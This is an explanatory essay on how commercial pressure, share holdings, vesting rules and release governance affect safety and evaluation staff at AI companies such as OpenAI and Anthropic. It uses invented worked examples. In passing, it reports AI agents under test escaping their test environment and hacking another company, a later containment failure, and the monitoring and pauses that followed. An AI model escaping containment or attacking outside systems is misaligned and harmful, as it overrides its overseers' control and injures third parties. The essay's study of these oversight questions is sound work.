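# Commercial pressure on safety and evaluation staff in AI companies

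## Who does safety work in an AI company, and what would equal pressure mean?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell access to the large AI models they train. They also employ people to find out whether those models are dangerous and to make them safer. This work sometimes gives a company a reason to release a model later, to fewer customers, or not at all, but the safety staff's pay comes from a business that depends on releases. They have a conflict of interest because their private gain could sway a judgement that others trust them to make.

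Commercial pressure means any influence on a person's work that comes from the company's need for revenue, investment or a lead over rivals. Probably everyone in an AI company feels some of it, but it is less clear whether safety staff feel it as strongly as capability and product staff do, and whether it pushes them the same way. Safety staff are the employees whose main job is to study, reduce or report the risks of the company's models. They include evaluation staff, who test models for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour before and after release. Capability staff train models to be more able, and product staff turn models into services, launch them, and are responsible for use and revenue.

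### From training run to launch

Capability staff train a model first on a large body of text and then, in a second phase, shape it into a usable assistant. Much of that second phase is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Safety staff now have a part in this phase too. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI then extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning in which its stronger models use tools. A likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams together. OpenAI expects them to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

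Evaluation staff start testing before a model is finished. Anthropic tested several training snapshots of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model sold with stricter and looser safeguards. One was a "helpful-only" version with the safeguards removed, because refusals would have hidden how well the model could answer dangerous questions. For the biology tests, panels of experts and non-experts probed the model for help with weapons, five biologists with doctorates worked alongside language-model specialists for 16 hours, and a sequence-design task compared the model with 57 human participants. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, though outside testers also contributed to the launch decision. It is harder to say who the testers are at OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that the Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether the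 company's team for assessing catastrophic risks still exists. The newspaper wrote that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, and OpenAI says it remains.

A safety framework attaches consequences to test results. It is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for, what it does about them and who decides. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since published their own, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now build on the idea. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists a testing schedule and conditions for halting development among the shared features.

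A framework takes effect through its thresholds, which are levels of ability or risk that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. Anthropic's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, for instance, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. The company may not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development.

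For years, no model reached the upper level. In September 2026, Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reported that Astra, a model strong at finding and exploiting security flaws, was the first to trigger OpenAI's tougher safeguards. By November OpenAI was selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, that it rated Critical for cybersecurity and High in two other areas, according to extracts from its safety report in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A company can therefore still sell a model that crosses a threshold, though it may have to do more work and add restrictions first.

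Test scores don't always settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so somebody has to make a judgement. Anthropic wrote that it could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passed the lower biological threshold, and treated the model as though it had. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who publishes as thezvi, complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that he could not tell what score would have triggered the higher threshold.

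A second group of safety staff builds the safeguards. Anthropic (2026) describes a layered design it first set out in 2024: access rules for vetted customers, classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers as they pass), slower, more thorough checks afterwards, and a procedure for patching newly found ways around the defences.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft the risk assessment, colleagues criticise it, and executives then give final approval. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the leadership. Meanwhile, product staff have a service ready and a release date in mind. The company publishes a safety report, called a system card, with the model. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, about 40 of which present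 the model's scores on coding, science, office work and other abilities, so it is useful to buyers as well as critics.

OpenAI now releases models in two stages, first to employees for practical work and then to the public. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each new stage. The company says that these requirements slow its releases, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Testing continues after launch. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests that staff repeat on each generation of models, observation of models in real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour.

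AI companies say little publicly about how managers score individual employees, so the table below is an inference from what each job produces. Practice will vary by company and manager.

| Group | What managers are likely to judge | What a delay does to that record |
|---|---|---|
| Capability staff | How able the new model is, and how fast the next one improves | Little, if training continues; a lot, if training stops |
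| Product staff | Launch dates, use and revenue | Missed dates and missed targets |
| Evaluation staff | Whether tests catch real dangers, and whether results arrive in time | Can count as good work, or as lateness |
| Staff who build safeguards | Misuse stopped, and harmless requests let through | Often means that the company is waiting for them |
| Long-range alignment researchers | Research findings, and methods that other teams adopt | Little directly |

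The two standards in the entry for evaluation staff can conflict. A tester who asks for three more weeks to investigate a strange result does better on the first standard and worse on the second.

### Safety work that sells, and safety work that does not

A good part of safety work is product development. Customers want a model that does what they ask and does not embarrass them, and a company that can block abuse can sell to more people. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity allow the company to offer Fable to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

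Better safeguards also annoy fewer customers. When Fable blocks a request in one of those fields, an older model answers instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than its predecessor, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as equally robust. If that is right, the staff responsible improved the product in a way a sales team would want. Safety measures can still conflict with customers' interests. Amelia Glaese, the OpenAI vice president who oversees its safety work, warned that the extra measures for Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, and customers whose work is stopped may blame the people who built the filter.

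Testing for dangerous abilities is much harder to reconcile with sales goals. Its best commercial outcome is that the launch goes ahead on time. A worrying result can mean weeks of further work, fewer permitted customers or no launch. Customers and governments may trust a company that tests well, but that benefit arrives slowly and nobody can trace it to a particular test. The commercial harm from a worrying result is easy to tie to a specific date and team.

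Long-range alignment research asks how to keep future systems, perhaps far more able than people, acting as their makers intend. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly in September 2026 that the company does not yet have a plan to solve that problem for superintelligence. Because this research earns nothing soon, commercial pressure on it is likely to show up in budgets, well before any launch. Former Meta employees told CNBC in 2025, in a report that NBC Los Angeles carried, that the company's product-focused AI group had been drawing computing power and staff away from its long-range research lab. Meta said that its commitment to the lab remained strong. The lab did general research rather than safety work, so the case shows only how work with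 distant returns can lose resources inside an AI company.

Anthropic's own policy commits the company to publishing a list of safety goals, partly because work on them can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities" and would otherwise be hard to fund and staff. Nolan reports that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have also argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, since more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. That is a fair point about instruction-following, but it has little bearing on a test of whether the company should sell the model at all.

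### What a delay costs

The most obvious cost of delaying a launch is lost sales. Anthropic charges $8 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that Fable 5.2 reads and $40 for every million that it writes, and it collects none of this before launch. Existing customers mostly keep paying for the older model in the meantime, so the company loses only the extra business that the new one would have brought. Anthropic published the system card for version 5.1 in September 2026 and launched version 5.2 on November 9, so a model may be the newest on offer for only about two months. A month's delay would then take away half of the period when it sells best, unless its successor is also delayed.

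Businesses that pay by the token can also send next month's work to whichever company has the better model, and some may not come back. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Investors value an AI company largely on growth that has not happened yet, and a late flagship model gives them a reason to doubt that growth. Their doubts matter more when a company is preparing to list on the stock market, as OpenAI and Anthropic both are in late 2026.

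Pausing a training run also costs money, because the company still has to pay salaries and computer leases. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. A second containment failure, on September 20, led it to halt the training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Monitoring is an ongoing expense as well, and OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored.

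A pause affects some staff more than others. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued during the August pause. The interruption therefore fell mainly on research. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new, more secure systems first, so safety researchers had a shorter wait than most other researchers. A hold just before launch would instead delay product staff, while capability staff could get on with the next model.

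The August pause also complicates the idea that safety costs money and speed earns it, because a containment failure caused the delay. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing alone for investigating the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Stronger precautions in the spring might have been cheaper. That case is hard to make inside a company because a delay affects this quarter's figures, while no figures record the savings from preventing an accident.

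### Exposure, direction and authority

"The same pressure" can mean several things, which can be separated by comparing people's exposure, direction and authority. Exposure is how much a person stands to lose in pay, shares, standing or career if a release is delayed. Direction is whether the job rewards launching on time, finding problems, or a mix of the two. Authority is what the person can decide. An adviser can only make recommendations, while someone with a veto can stop a release alone.

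In an invented case, Ines tests whether a company's AI models can help people make biological weapons, and Paul runs the launch of a coding service. Each holds $1 million of the company's shares. Ines finds a result close to a threshold, executives delay the model for six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and the shares fall 2%. Ines and Paul each lose $20,000 on paper. Paul also misses his launch date, which his manager scores him on. Ines's manager scores her on whether her tests catch real dangers, and regards the delay as proof that they do. Their shares expose them equally, but Paul has more to lose from the delay and so more reason to want it to end.

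Now suppose that Ines reports to the executive in charge of the launch, who scores her on finishing her tests by the planned date. Her shares and the model are the same, but she now has much the same reason as Paul to hope for a clean result. The pressure a person feels also depends on what they care about. Drake Thomas, a safety employee at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of surviving AI, a remark quoted in Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. A social media post is weak evidence of what someone would do with real money at stake, but it illustrates how equal holdings can put unequal pressure on two people.

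Authority affects who gets pressured. If Ines only advises, an executive who wants the launch can overrule her without changing her mind. If she has a veto, the executive has to change her mind, so she may face more pressure than Paul even though they have the same shares and salary.

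## What do safety staff gain or lose when a release is delayed?

Before Ines can delay anything, she has to decide whether to tell anyone about her result. She may care most about people outside the company. Leaving that aside for a moment, the effect of speaking up on her own money and career is roughly:

expected personal change = −p·E·d − K + q·B

Here p is the chance that her concern changes the decision, E is the value of her shares, and d is the fraction of that value that a changed decision would wipe out. K is the harm to her career from speaking up, such as a slower promotion or a lost job. In the last term, which is the only gain, q is the chance that others later see she was right, and B is what that recognition is worth to her. If the total is negative, keeping quiet is better for her personally.

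Suppose Ines now holds $2 million in shares and thinks her concern has a 10% chance of changing the decision. If a delay would lower the share price by 1%, her expected loss on the shares is 10% × $2 million × 1%, or $2,000. If her result would end a whole product line and lower the price by 30%, her expected loss is $60,000. These figures are invented, but there would still be a gap with most other figures. Shares therefore give a tester little reason to hide a problem that takes a few weeks to fix, but much more reason to hide one that nobody knows how to fix.

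For short delays, her career probably matters more than her shares. If speaking up lowers her expected future pay by $5,000, she would lose more on her shares only if the delay cut their price by more than 2.5%.

The more influence someone has over a release, the more their shares matter. If Ines had a veto, p would be 100% and the two price falls would cost her $20,000 and $600,000. Executives have that kind of influence and far larger holdings. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in court that he owns shares worth roughly $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. A 1% fall in the share price would reduce the value of his shares by about $300 million.

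A delay can also protect the share price, because releasing a harmful model may lead to lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. Suppose a delay lowers the share price by 1%, but releasing the model as it stands carries a 10% chance of an accident that would cut the price by 40%. The delay then avoids an expected loss of 4%, so d is −3%, and raising the concern is worth $6,000 to Ines. Her shares give her a financial reason to be cautious in this case, but not when most of the harm would fall on outsiders who cannot sue or cannot trace it to the company. They also poorly reflect the harm from very large accidents, because the most she can lose on them is $2 million, however many people get hurt.

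Safety staff get little recognition for a warning that succeeds. If Ines, a safety employee, persuades the company to hold a model back, the harm she warned about doesn't happen, and her colleagues remember only the delay. Suppose the model has an 11% chance of causing visible harm if it is released, and a 1% chance of later being shown to be dangerous if it is held back. If Ines has a 10% chance of changing the decision, her chance of looking right is 90% × 11% + 10% × 1%, or 10%. If she has a 90% chance of changing it, her chance of looking right falls to 2%, so the more persuasive she is, the less likely she is to get credit.

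### The same sum for a product manager

Paul, who runs the launch, holds $2 million, as Ines does, and has noticed the same problem. He also has a 10% chance of changing the decision if he backs a delay. His career cost (K in the table) is $20,000, compared with $5,000 for Ines, because he misses his own launch date. Recognition for being right (B) is worth $10,000 to him and $50,000 to her, because nobody hired him to find dangers. Both have a 10% chance of receiving it.

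| Who speaks up, and what follows | Shares | Career | Recognition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, short delay (1% fall) | −$2,000 | −$5,000 | +$5,000 | −$2,000 |
| Paul, short delay (1% fall) | −$2,000 | −$20,000 | +$1,000 | −$21,000 |
| Ines, end of a product line (30% fall) | −$60,000 | −$5,000 | +$5,000 | −$60,000 |
| Paul, end of a product line (30% fall) | −$60,000 | −$20,000 | +$1,000 | −$79,000 |

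Paul stands to lose about ten times as much as Ines from a short delay because of the difference between their jobs. When the whole product line is at stake, their potential losses are fairly close because the shares far outweigh that difference. Both would probably suffer more harm to their careers as well, since Paul might lose his job along with the product and Ines would have many angry colleagues. So if real jobs resemble these, safety staff are much freer than product staff to ask for three more weeks, but only slightly freer to recommend stopping altogether.

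### Effort goes to what the manager can count

Incentives also affect how a tester spends her time before she has a result to report. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled jobs with several tasks in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employee divides effort between tasks, and the employer sees only a noisy measure of each task's output. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to each measure. The employee puts more effort into each task until the extra bonus is no longer worth the extra effort.

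When tasks compete for the same hours, a higher bonus on one reduces the effort spent on the others. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer who can't measure an important task well enough to reward it may do best to weaken the bonus on the task that is easy to measure. In some cases the best contract is a flat wage. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores spends less time on curiosity and clear thinking.

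Suppose an evaluator named Ines earns a $500 bonus for each test she finishes on time, and each test takes five hours. Investigating an odd result would take 40 hours, enough time for eight tests, so she would lose $4,000 in bonuses, and most odd results turn out to be nothing. Her manager can count the tests she finishes on time, but not the dangers she would have found by investigating. Without the bonus, the company might get its tests a little later, but Ines would no longer lose money by following up an odd result.

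A flat wage works only if people do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay, as the theory assumes they will. That seems reasonable for testers, many of whom took the job because they worry about the risks. The theory also gives employers a reason to put easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs, so that a strong bonus for the first kind doesn't draw effort away from the second. That is an argument against asking a launch team to look for dangers in its spare time.

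Staff who hold company shares gain from anything that raises the share price. Investors see launches and revenue every quarter but little of the testing, so shares tend to reward finishing on time, as a deadline bonus would. The effect on a tester's daily work is probably weak, because one person's work barely moves the price.

### What staff hold, and when they can sell it

Public pay figures do not separate safety staff from other employees, so estimating a realistic E takes some guesswork. This estimate starts from Anthropic's share prospectus. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports that after June 30, 2026 the company's board approved about 91 million restricted stock units, worth $5.8 billion. These are promises of shares that vest, or become the employee's own, in stages. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files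 Its S-1*. An even split would give each of them about $1.1 million. The real split was surely uneven, but $2 million is a believable holding for a tester.

How much an employee stands to gain or lose from a delay probably depends more on when they joined than on their job title. Investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 per Anthropic share in March 2025, and the company sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026. A tester who received $135,000 of shares at the March 2025 price would have held about $2 million at the listing. A product manager who received shares at about $64 in the summer of 2026 would have gained roughly 30%. An early safety researcher can therefore have more to lose from a halt than a recently hired product manager.

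Staff at a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of people with at least two years' service, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026) notes that Anthropic's sales while private were smaller than comparable ones at OpenAI, where more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. Sellers needed to have held their shares for two years, so a newly hired tester could not have sold any. In August 2026 OpenAI bought another $7 billion of shares from its staff, according to Rahmoune's *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de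 dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (2026).

OpenAI's staff are still waiting for a public market for their shares. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* reports that chief executive Sam Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing timing and AI safety. The wait could increase what staff stand to lose from a delayed release, since a bad safety result in the months before a listing might postpone the day when they can freely sell their shares.

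Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Its staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results, early in 2027. After that, most must use preset trading plans, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. An employee sets the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, then waits at least 30 days, or 60 for many staff, before the sale. Other large technology companies mostly reserve such plans for senior managers.

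If Ines worked at Anthropic and sold all the shares she could in the first two windows, her holding would fall from $2 million to $1.1 million, and her expected loss from ending a product line would fall from $60,000 to $33,000. She could schedule the rest for sale over the following months, but the sale plans and insider-trading law would both prevent her from selling the day after she found a dangerous result. Under the plans, she would still hold her remaining shares while deciding whether to report it.

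Anthropic's founders, who approve the releases, will stay exposed to the share price for longer than testers who want to sell all their shares. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that the seven co-founders cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days. Chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei did each sell about $280 million of shares early, to the banks running the offering, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. Other insiders can sell in batches that run well into 2027, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

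It is still hard to estimate d after a listing, even though the company then has a market price every trading day. On November 24, in Anthropic's first week of trading, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought their strongest unreleased models too dangerous to release. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* noted that Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price the same day. They closed down 6.5% at $81.91, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. But technology shares were falling generally, and investors were also worried about high valuations and the cost of data centres, so nobody can say how much of the drop, if any, was due to the Axios report.

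In the same week, a holding worth $2 million at the offer price was worth about $2.34 million at the end of the first day and about $1.97 million three trading days later. If a short delay lowered the price by 1%, that holding would lose $20,000, compared with the $370,000 it lost over those three days. Anthropic told Axios that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", but for most of its staff, the personal cost of a few weeks' delay would be too small to distinguish from ordinary price movements.

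Many Anthropic employees have pledged to donate some of their shares. The company matches these donations three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for people whose offer letters came on or after May 17, 2024. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate that staff may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company might add $53 billion.

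Donation matching can worsen the conflict of interest for staff who pledge shares to charity. Suppose Ines qualifies for the three-to-one match and pledges half of her $2 million. She keeps $1 million and her chosen charities can expect $4 million. A 30% fall in the share price would then cost her $300,000 and the charities $1.2 million. If she cares about the charities' money as much as her own, she has $5 million at stake instead of $2 million, and her expected loss from ending a product line rises from $60,000 to $150,000. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the donated money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given sum, so a tester could sincerely come to believe that a high share price is good for safety.

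Pledging to charity also gives employees some influence. According to thezvi, a special class of employee shares carries votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to what each person has pledged.

### Should testers hold shares at all?

In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024), Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, argued that companies could avoid giving risk evaluators a stake in the share price by paying them in cash. Nearly all AI company staff receive much of their pay in equity, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. Scholl argued that this equity would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models, so the people responsible for warning about dangerous models stand to lose large sums by doing so.

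The argument also requires that the prospect of losing money sways people's judgement. A reader objected that anyone money could sway was the wrong person for the job. Scholl replied that it will rarely be obvious that a result threatens humanity, and that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the evidence is ambiguous.

The premise about how companies pay is well supported. Scholl pointed to job advertisements for safety roles at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of which offered equity. Equity matters less at Google DeepMind, whose staff hold shares in Alphabet, because Alphabet's share price also depends on advertising and much else. The premise about falling value is convincing if a company stops building models, but weak if it launches a month late. "Large sums" is accurate for someone whose warning is sure to succeed, but it exaggerates the expected loss for an adviser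 whose warning has a 10% chance of success. The premise about ambiguity fits the record well, since hopes about the share price could easily influence a judgement as uncertain as Anthropic's on Mythos 5.1 and biological weapons.

People disagree about how much equity influences staff. When the debate resumed in 2025, an Anthropic employee with equity said they rarely thought about their shares when arguing for measures that would cost the company money. They felt more pressure from friends at work, from having a stable and respected job, and from wanting to stay in the know. Someone else replied that people do not notice everything that influences them. Both could be right. If the employee is right, paying staff in cash instead of equity would remove a small bias but leave the larger ones. K would also still be under pressure, because a tester paid only in cash still needs the salary.

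Paying testers in cash instead of equity has its own drawbacks. One participant in the 2024 discussion estimated that mid-level engineers at the big AI companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing the equity of 100 such testers would take about $60 million a year. That once seemed a lot for a company short of money, but Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash in June 2026. A harder problem is that anyone who took cash in place of Anthropic shares in March 2025 missed a nearly fifteenfold rise. If testers miss such gains while capability staff enjoy them, some good researchers will choose capability work. The company would also have to decide who counts as a tester, and moving in and out of the role would be more awkward. Regulators have faced similar questions about the pay of risk officers in banks.

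Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised what he considered the strongest objection to paying testers in cash instead of shares. He argued that if testers hold as many shares as everyone else, their warnings are more credible because giving them costs the testers money. Colleagues will also see them as ordinary members of the company rather than outsiders from a rival camp, and so be more likely to respect an unwelcome decision. Scholl disagreed, arguing that a company should estimate the risk objectively and then do what it had planned to do at that level of risk. If the outcome depends on how loyal the tester seems, Scholl thought, the company's safety process is broken. Greenblatt agreed but did not expect AI companies to have a process that worked so well. He still favored paying testers in cash.

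They disagree about whether it is more common for testers to stay silent or for companies to ignore them. In the formula, holding shares raises p, because people believe the tester, but it also raises the amount the tester stands to lose by speaking. Suppose a warning has a 10% chance of changing the decision if the tester holds shares, and a 5% chance if the tester is paid only in cash. Shares then lead to more changed decisions only if they silence fewer than half of the testers who would otherwise have spoken. Nobody has measured either effect. The case for shares also depends on colleagues knowing what the tester stands to lose, and few companies publish that internally.

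Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. When Scholl asked why he felt comfortable taking equity, Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, for him and even more for the company's leaders, and said he did not want it to lead him into decisions that made a catastrophe more likely. He took the equity partly for the money he could donate, but also for security, freedom in later career choices, the chance to fund his own projects, and his family. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or see the shares lose value, and said he might give them up later.

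Carlsmith also distinguished several proposals that people tend to confuse. A company could pay nobody in equity, pay only its safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay the same, pay safety staff less, or expect them to turn down their equity voluntarily. The last two would make safety jobs less attractive to researchers who care about both safety and money, which he thought described many strong researchers. This objection doesn't apply to Scholl's proposal if the cash matches the value of the equity, but that is difficult to arrange when the equity may multiply in value.

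### Leaving, and speaking out afterwards

An employee who raises a concern risks part of the value of her shares, and only if the concern succeeds, while one who resigns is certain to lose all her unvested shares. If all of Ines's $2 million were still unvested, resigning in protest would cost her all of it, compared with an expected $60,000 for staying and recommending that the company end a product line.

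Vesting rules often include a "cliff", an initial period in which nothing vests. In SmartAsset's example of a typical technology-company grant, 20,000 shares vest over four years with a one-year cliff. Someone who leaves after 11 months gets nothing, and someone who leaves after 12 gets 5,000 shares. This puts heavy pressure on new staff to keep their jobs until the cliff ends, whatever they find before then.

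New employees at OpenAI no longer have to work for a set period before their equity starts to vest. The company cut that period from 12 months to six in April 2025 and dropped it that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The same article reports that Elon Musk's company xAI had made a similar change. According to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025), the aim was to let new employees take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they received any equity. OpenAI was competing for staff and presumably had engineers in mind, but the change helps a new tester just as much. She no longer risks losing her first block of shares if she reports an awkward finding in her third month.

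The risk of losing shares can also keep people quiet after they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their equity, including vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, although the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

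That is a far larger deterrent than anything in the earlier examples. A tester with a concern can tell herself that raising it probably won't move the share price. Kokotajlo couldn't reason that way, because what he stood to lose depended only on whether he signed. The terms covered departing staff in general, but they most affected people with criticisms to make, such as safety staff who left over safety. Because of the terms, when several safety researchers left OpenAI that spring with little or no explanation, outsiders couldn't tell whether they had no complaints or had signed.

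After the news site Vox revealed the agreements in May 2024, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have been in its documents. The company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed, and released them from the non-disparagement terms unless those terms were mutual. Kokotajlo could therefore keep the shares he had been prepared to lose, though he still had to protect confidential information. OpenAI later said that it would treat current and former staff alike in its share sales, which removed a less obvious way to punish critics.

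Capability staff can also give up equity by leaving. Jacob Coxon, a capability researcher, left Anthropic in 2026 after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first phase of making a model. His warning was about the race between companies, and he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors.

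"I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," a former Anthropic employee told a reporter for Axios' *Scoop* after resigning. He was using the argument from costly warnings, and it probably helped his message, since people often complain that such warnings are advertising. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might gain value if his resignation hurt only Anthropic. But he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and called for more coordination and perhaps a temporary pause, so he was probably not trying to raise OpenAI's value.

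Anthropic's six-month vesting cliff made his sacrifice easy to see. If he had resigned from OpenAI under its new rules, he would probably have left with a few months' worth of vested shares, and he could not have said that he had nothing to gain.

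## Who can stop a release?

Ines's chance of changing a decision depends on who makes it and what that person must do with her advice. Companies set this out in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which compares 12 of them, says new laws increasingly treat the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the decision in some detail, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have been vaguer.

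### OpenAI: advisers, executives and a board committee

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, evaluation staff run automated tests on each model it covers and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study, such as trials with outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose changes. OpenAI wants those proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

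The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the advisory group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses the chair and controls the budget for safeguards. An executive can let a difficult adviser's term run out instead of dismissing her. The group itself decides only whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. Without this power, an executive could avoid the whole process by calling a model too minor to review.

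Executives can also bypass advisers by not consulting them. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board that reviewed models before release. She said no when asked whether he was telling the truth. Murati left in 2024, so the episode predates the current framework, and her testimony is one side's account in a bitter lawsuit.

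The staff who test models also report to a manager. In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left, and the company put its safety department under Amelia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions. Chen may be right that this helps, because early objections are easier to act on. But the testers' boss is now also responsible for research. Glaese has at least been willing to delay research. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that she said in August that staff could not resume halted work until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

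The Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives and is a panel of directors on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's for-profit company. It had four members when Fortune (2025) described it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general made the committee's powers a condition of not objecting. The committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release even if the model is below the thresholds that would normally prevent one, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This veto is broader than the framework describes.

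The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the for-profit board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

Kolter testified in the same lawsuit that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had held up models on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, calls this testimony encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

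The campaign is less happy with the committee's resources. The committee's members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Without such staff, they have to rely on the company to tell them when something is wrong. Nobody outside OpenAI knows, for instance, whether the committee heard about the earlier containment failures before agents attacked Hugging Face. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only nonprofit director who didn't also sit on the for-profit board. Two directors who had recently joined both boards run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

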